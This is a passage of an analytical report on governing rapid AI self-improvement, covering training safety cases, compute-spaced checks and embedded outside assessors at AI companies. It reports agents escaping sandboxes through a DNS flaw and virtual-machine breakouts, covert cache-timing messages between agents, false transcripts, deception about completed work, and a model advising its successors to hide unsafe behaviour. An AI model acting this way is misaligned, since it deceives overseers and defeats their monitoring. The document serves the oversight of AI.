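If reviewers cannot keep up with the agents, a developer could make the agents wait. Under the same assumptions, a developer with 600 reviewers would have to cut the number of important changes to a tenth for people to approve them all, and one with 60 would have to cut it to a hundredth. This is the only response that keeps the Beijing rule as written, with a person approving every improvement.

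The delay caused by human approval would itself offer some protection. In Burtsev's model, a slow approval step could keep an improvement loop from becoming self-sustaining even if the reviewers never rejected anything.

A developer that waits for approval can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to automate that too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, while METR was still studying the company's speed-up, as ETV Bharat noted. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued instead that companies would pace the work safely on their own. President Trump called fears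 about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

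## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

People cannot approve every change AI agents make, but they could approve each large training run and write down why they think it is safe. OpenAI proposed this on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

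Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI had begun applying the guidelines internally when it published them and expected to keep revising them.

### What the case has to show

A training case combines claims about alignment training, containment and monitoring. It argues that training is unlikely to teach the model harmful behaviour, that a model that learned such behaviour anyway could not get out of its sealed environment, and that if it tried, people would notice in time to stop the run.

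The evidence about alignment training comes mostly from the data and the scoring rules. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, AI agents and people would check the training datasets, with the agents also cleaning them up, and automated graders would penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits above which the run would be blocked. If the limit had been 10 per cent of alignment-test responses showing such recognition, o3 would have exceeded it partway through its capability training, long before anyone examined the finished model.

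Graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they scored it, RL would reinforce whatever reasoning they rated highly, and a model could learn to cheat without writing down that it intended to. Monitors that read the reasoning would then find less evidence of cheating.

Developers would test containment by having checkpoints from the training run attack their own sandboxes and research networks. This is better than a fixed set of attacks because the attacker improves along with the model that the sandbox has to contain. Developers would also have to keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, because transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion contained false records.

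The monitoring claim is that software will catch nearly every instance of the known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means some false alarms. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert by a deadline. This would help when an alert goes unseen at night, but it would not have prevented the mistake of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff responded to an alert and let the test continue.

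IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a developer should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers, and undo the effects if necessary. This requirement is the most relevant to self-improvement, but it has attracted little attention. Without records of these uses, a developer could withdraw a faulty model while its successors kept learning from its output. Someone examining only a successor could not tell which older models had contributed to it.

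Three layers of protection are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. If each layer independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a run, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. But a single fault could defeat all three at once, such as a blind spot shared by the AI systems that clean the data, attack the sandbox and investigate alerts. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of total failure rises to about 5.1 per cent. OpenAI plans to use AI in all three layers, so a convincing safety case would have to explain why those systems do not share blind spots.

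thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list that would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice, but doubted that even all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the pattern of enumerating risks. A monitor trained to recognise known misbehaviour may do very well on its own tests and still miss something new.

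### Who decides

Once a safety case is finished, another colleague writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to the responsible head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

The leaders in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors are to have enough access to check its contents. The developer must have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole.

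All three vetoes belong to senior managers. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold every veto. He wants attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. The definition matters more once incidents affect performance reviews, because managers then have a reason to prefer a narrow one.

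### How a release case differs

Safety cases usually concern deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied them to development decisions, including training and fine-tuning.

Safety cases for release and for training require different arguments. Before a release, the developer can examine the model and state who will use it and with what tools. A training case has to cover a model that does not exist yet, since the run will change it, and a test on today's checkpoint may be out of date in a week. Much of the argument therefore has to rest on the safeguards around the run, and the developer has to renew it as the run goes on.

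OpenAI made a similar distinction in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people use the model. A safety case for a training run could therefore be sound even if the model should not be released, and a model that behaves well for customers may have come from a dangerous training run.

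OpenAI's release check worked in late September, when the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it. Scrapping the release did not settle whether that further training would be safe, which is the question a safety case for training would have to address.

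The September guidelines cover only RL, not pre-training, internal use or release. If researchers discovered a more efficient training algorithm in small experiments and then used it in pre-training, it could accelerate a takeoff for months before a model trained with it reached RL and needed a safety case. The November policy partly fills the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before release. But these are reviews of models, and a takeoff also depends on what researchers learn from the models.

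### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in RL on the company's latest models intended for customers. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face intrusion and preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That policy ties safeguards to a model's abilities. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent.

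OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep going for an hour even if OpenAI met both time limits.

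The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold when the post appeared, while researchers looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. This was an early form of the reasoning in a training case. Its weakness is that a larger run may produce behaviour that no smaller one did.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access. After the escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

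Training restarted on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published its guidelines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Models in training now use an "offline world" of stored web pages instead of the live internet. When OpenAI sent agents to attack the new arrangements, some escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Others passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and will keep the internet off until its safeguards justify access, but it has not said what safeguards would be enough.

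It also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. California alleges that in September people took two hours to intervene, and the system would hardly have shortened that delay.

OpenAI paused both times after agents had escaped, and in August also because of a dangerous ability. Neither pause was a response to a measured takeoff. A takeoff might involve no escape or dangerous ability, at least at first, so a developer also needs a rule that requires it to pause and check even when nothing has gone wrong.

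### Checks spaced by effective compute

Companies wrote rules like this in 2023. Anthropic's first safety policy required a check for dangerous abilities each time effective compute had grown 4-fold. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework required one at least every time effective compute doubled. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would fine-tune a model to bring out dangerous abilities and then test it with and without safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient.

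A rule tied to effective compute has the advantage that checks come closer together as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the time it takes to grow *k*-fold, in months, is

12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

For instance, five times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient would produce 15-fold growth in a year. Growth of 1,000-fold a year represents a takeoff here.

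| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap between checks, 4-fold rule | Gap between checks, 2-fold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Anthropic's policy also required a check every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute roughly doubles in three months if it grows 15-fold a year, but rises 5.6-fold if it grows 1,000-fold a year. A calendar rule alone would therefore allow far more change between checks when growth is fast, which is when the checks matter most.

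An examination that takes six weeks, or about 1.4 months, fits easily into every gap in the table except the shortest. If effective compute grew 1,000-fold in a year, the 2-fold rule would require ten examinations, or 420 days of work for a single team. If training continued during each examination, effective compute would grow 2.2-fold by the end of it, and the next examination would already be overdue.

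A developer could pause training to wait for each result. If all progress halted for the six weeks, effective compute would double about every 79 days instead of every 37, and yearly growth would fall from 1,000-fold to about 25-fold. The waiting alone would slow the takeoff a great deal, even if every examination found nothing. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers would keep improving algorithms while the training run was paused.

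### Jumps between checks

Capabilities may also change too abruptly for spaced checks to catch. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a 5-fold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change over a 3-fold increase or less. If so, Anthropic's spacing between checks might be unsafe, and OpenAI's might be wiser if OpenAI could stick to it.

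If checks come at every 4-fold increase, a change that takes a 5-fold increase to emerge will always include at least one check. A change that takes a 3-fold increase can fall entirely between two checks, and will do so about one time in five (1 − ln 3 / ln 4) if it is equally likely to begin at any point on a logarithmic scale. With checks at every 2-fold increase, at least one would always fall within that change, but the examiners might still see only a half-formed ability and underestimate what it would become. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* also argues that no small team can find everything that internet users will get a model to do after release, so companies should leave a margin when they set their thresholds.

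Continuous monitoring during a run partly answers the objection because it leaves no gap between checks in which a model's abilities could jump. But it detects only what a model does, so it misses abilities the model has not yet used. Spaced tests are still better at finding these, which is a reason to use both.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed spacing checks by capability. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls as prediction improves. A model that always gave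 the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity reflects what a model has learned more directly than computation does, but it is an awkward basis for a common rule. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Much of what RL adds is better reasoning of this kind, so a model could become far more capable during RL, the stage OpenAI's safety cases cover, without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them.

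### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Under its policy, Anthropic also asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This excludes a brief burst of progress from one unusually good model and faster progress that comes from extra chips or staff rather than AI.

Both conditions are sensible, but they make the test hard to apply. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the acceleration in METR's estimate of 1.9, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling. Applying the same share to METR's whole range, from 1.5 to 2.8, gives 1.4 to 2.4, so the evidence is compatible with AI having doubled the pace or not.

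Waiting to see whether a doubling lasts also gives models time to advance before a company can declare the threshold met. If the company required six months of evidence, its models would meanwhile make as much progress as previously took a year, or four years if the pace had risen eightfold. Relying partly on expectations of future models, as Anthropic did in November, avoids some of this delay but risks a false alarm.

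An examiner with only one finished model could not apply the test. They would need at least two models to estimate a rate, and records of whether people or AI did the research to attribute that rate to AI.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable from the company's point of view, since a pause by one developer may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But if two close rivals adopted the same condition, neither would be bound to pause, because neither would have a significant lead, and they would be under the most pressure to hurry at just that time.

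Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without being required to. InfoCom reports that the company is delaying the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with any safety incident. Anthropic's existing models can still help with research during the delay.

OpenAI hopes common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals. It cites the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause, which it undertook without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Its proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what role governments would have.

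### The developer as its own judge

Under all these rules, a company decides whether its own evidence is good enough. OpenAI's senior leaders judge the safety case, and Anthropic judges whether progress has doubled. Each company would lose time if it judged strictly.

AI companies' safety policies have so far contained few commitments that outsiders could hold them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers and found a median of about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by a peer would have scored 54 per cent. Many commitments were so vague that readers could not determine whether a company had kept them. The low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, and they predate OpenAI's guidelines, some of which are much more specific. For example, anyone with access to the records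 could check whether a run paused when nobody answered an alert, but it would be much harder to check whether the chief scientist gave a dissent the weight it deserved.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, has left the company and described its culture as "broken". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as saying that the company, as it moves from one launch to the next, "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wants layers of redundancy like those in nuclear plants and busy airports, so that inevitable human errors do not lead to disaster. A written dissent and several vetoes provide some redundancy, but the people who can use them all work for the same company and face the same launch dates.

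OpenAI's recent decisions to stop training twice and give up a release, all at a commercial cost, are some evidence on the other side. But the training pauses came after its agents had already reached systems they were not supposed to access. A safety case has to persuade people to stop before any incident has happened, and there is no public example yet of an OpenAI leader vetoing a run because of a safety case. Outsiders may soon be able to see more, since thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent assessors, whose first work is to complement its safety cases.

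## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders had studied unreleased models before the four assessors signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. In February and March, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents in their own work, and whether those agents could begin to operate outside the companies' control.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed each company's models, practices and safeguards together, an approach it calls entity-based. It designed the process so that it could repeat assessments at intervals without waiting for a release. The assessment therefore also covers models that a company never releases.

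Each of the four companies let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw written reasoning. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public facts could appear, METR wrote a public report on all four.

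METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

The evidence about means came partly from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth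 and anticipating an opponent, skills that a rogue deployment would need if the company started looking for it.

To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which is sensible because models may recognise a test.

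METR thought companies could probably detect harmful plans by reading the models' reasoning, because the most advanced models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR also found weaknesses in these systems.

METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

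The intrusion at Hugging Face four months later fits this conclusion fairly well. OpenAI's agents acted without permission for days before the company noticed, but it identified them within a day of starting to investigate. It is debatable whether they were a rogue deployment, since they were running in a test that OpenAI had authorised.

An examiner with only the finished model could have measured some of its abilities, but could not have assessed the company's monitoring or learned about incidents the company had reported privately. Training was harder for METR to assess than internal deployment. METR considered what incentives the companies' training methods created, but the access it describes does not include training data or earlier checkpoints.

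### What the companies could withhold

Any company could leave the exercise without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, which METR calls a silent exit. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Silent exits could also make the industry look safer than it is. If half of all companies had a serious problem, half of those left when they learned what METR had found, and no others left, only a third of the remaining companies would have a serious problem.

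The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It chose not to contest every redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

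METR says that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. I don't think these compromises make the overall finding less credible, but they prevent anyone from using the report to find out which company had the weakest safeguards, which is probably the first thing a regulator would want to know.

METR had somewhat more independence than in earlier work, when companies sometimes required it to submit reports for approval. This time the companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but not block publication.

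The assessment also went out of date quickly. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended and a week after an OpenAI agent had left the first known message for other agents. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. If a developer's research output doubled every four months, it would be about 1.4 times its March level when METR published and nearly 5 times that level by mid-December. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4 times its March level at publication and 512 times by mid-December. An assessment once or twice a year might be adequate now but far too infrequent during a takeoff.

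### From pledges to Accenture

An assessor who works inside a company can follow events as they happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It also argues that some risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

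On 12 September, Amodei published a plan to slow the field, with embedded assessors as its first step. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and spoke of "employee-like access". The dispute has since centred on that phrase, because an ordinary employee can read internal discussions and talk to colleagues without asking the company first.

Within a week, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consultancy Accenture as the company's first embedded assessor. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic says embedded assessors could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, speak to staff, and check whether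 the company keeps its safety commitments.

The choice was awkward because Accenture already had business with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its assessments. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

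Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser standard, requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consultancy could meet this standard, because losing one client would not ruin it, but it would still have a reason to avoid embarrassing a business partner.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in late September. The companies agreed to independent evaluations, but the accord is voluntary and asks for less than Amodei and Altman had already promised. A company could give an outside auditor only limited access and still reasonably say it had honoured the accord.

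### METR's access at Anthropic

The fullest access so far is METR's at Anthropic, which announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

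Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what the company removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Someone familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

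Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
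- The highest level adds employee-like access. METR was the only evaluator there when Anthropic announced the system.

METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. This makes it more independent than Accenture, though it still needs companies to give it access.

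Anthropic does not give assessors access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. Of these, architecture matters most for a takeoff, because a better one can get more from the same computation, and assessors who cannot see it may struggle to explain a jump in progress. METR had also used information about architecture in the Frontier Risk Report, to establish that the leading models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a new design let models do this, monitors that read the written reasoning would miss part of what the models were thinking.

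Anthropic's reason for withholding architectural details from outside evaluators is that the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The concern is real, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Clubic, though, Anthropic generally tries to share these details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of experience behind them, and says six people cannot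 audit a leading AI company.

He is right if auditing means reading everything. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, so six people working 40 hours each would have less than nine seconds per transcript. But they could easily read the 50 or so that reach Anthropic's staff. If they also read a random sample of the rest, and chose that sample themselves, they could do a good job of checking whether the software had picked the right ones.

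METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks after the announcement, shows the limits of a right to publish. METR was able to report a speed-up that Anthropic might have preferred to announce itself, but the company's redactions meant that readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI set out its own ideas in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Ahmad proposed that assessors examine safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether the team had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or the evasion of restrictions. Companies would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

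The agreements of 16 November cover much less than this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them.

| Assessor | Stage covered | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training, testing and internal deployment | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, code, records of OpenAI's interventions, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
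| METR | OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Checkpoints, the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records | Short-term; the first phase covers one run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents and some researchers | Six weeks from early December | Editorial control, but nothing about models used only internally; OpenAI may request redactions |
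| Goodfire | Training runs | The internal activity of models, which it analyses on its own platform | Short-term | General findings as the work proceeds; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the broadest remit. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests cannot elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team can query intermediate checkpoints and see the rewards the model received in training. An examiner brought in at release would normally have neither kind of access.

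Earlier joint work suggests why checkpoints are useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope.

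The agreement with Transluce is the clearest about money and disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

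Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction for anyone worried about a takeoff. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on the internal model helping to build the next one, the board committee would learn both findings, but the public would learn only the first. A longer assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027.

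Goodfire is the least like an auditor. thezvi thinks its role sounds like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good by not selling. Its research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will probably learn little from it about whether OpenAI is being careful.

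### The dispute over employee-like access

None of the four has the access that Altman promised, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

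Restricting conversations in this way could hide a problem even if everyone behaves honestly. Suppose one employee in 20 knows about a fault and the assessors may interview 20 people. If the assessors chose them at random, they would have about a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one person who knew (1 − 0.95^20). If the company chose them, the chance could be close to zero, even if managers had simply picked the people who knew the official procedures best. An employee who raised a concern would also have to accept that the company would find out. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

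Information the Apollo team learns in conversation is also difficult to publish, because it needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the investigators examine, or let it set different terms for each investigator. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The article's main factual points about access match what Transluce and Apollo Research published themselves, so they don't depend on the magazine's neutrality.

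Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed took the same view. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment, and he says nobody had a good answer.

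Recently dismissed employees may be inclined to think badly of OpenAI, but Balesni's account matches the Reuters report that the company wanted significant control over publication, and the terms that followed are public. The reason for the dismissals is less clear. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed all three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other employees from speaking openly to the new assessors.

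OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and Ahmad says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. That may be accurate, because the accord requires less than Altman demanded.

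The lack of standards reasonably explains some of the differences between the agreements, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI gave METR much less access than Anthropic had a month earlier, when Anthropic had no standards to follow either. Confidentiality is a better argument, since training methods are valuable and assessors move between rival companies. But it is a stronger reason to limit what assessors may publish than whom they may talk to. Anthropic handles the risk with binding agreements and a closed METR team, whose work even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see.

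thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. In its September document, OpenAI had wanted assessors to do a version of that job by asking whether teams kept to the conditions of their safety cases. thezvi still welcomes the agreements, as does Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes. Calvin finds METR's task extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step towards better ones.

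Some critics would prefer not to rely on private auditors because they expect the same conflicts of interest that occur in accounting. They want governments to regulate AI companies instead, which could include compulsory audits.

### Who would notice a takeoff

All four OpenAI assessments concern how models behave or how well OpenAI can detect bad behaviour. As OpenAI and the assessors describe them, none measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

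A takeoff could happen while every agent did exactly what researchers asked. In Burtsev's terms, the reproduction number for AI research would have risen above 1. Apollo Research could correctly confirm all four of its claims, METR could correctly find nothing wrong in the training run, and Transluce could correctly judge the alignment tests excellent, yet nobody would have been responsible for noticing the acceleration. METR might see a model improve unusually fast between checkpoints, but it could not tell from a single run whether each generation was arriving sooner than the last.

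Apollo Research's work is the most directly relevant to self-improvement, because it will look for models that try to undermine the alignment of their successors. UA.News reports that OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An assessor with access to the training records could look for such instructions. This would help protect the self-improvement process from sabotage, but would not show how fast it was progressing.

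Of these arrangements, only METR's work at Anthropic has measured the pace of progress, in a November study. METR needed internal evidence for that study, and the publicly disclosed terms of its work with OpenAI do not offer most of that evidence. Accenture and SecureBio have other tasks. If METR ended its work at Anthropic, it is unclear who would take over the measurement.

Burtsev's example of two companies that learn from each other suggests that someone should also assess developers together. METR is well placed to do this because it works with several. But Anthropic needs rules that keep METR's Anthropic team separate in order to trust it, and those rules make it hard to combine what the team learns with evidence from OpenAI. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR avoided this difficulty by collecting information on the pace of progress from all four companies in one exercise. The report's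 public conclusions were about rogue deployments, but METR could ask the same companies about acceleration when it repeats the exercise, if they agree to take part again.

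## What existing law requires before release

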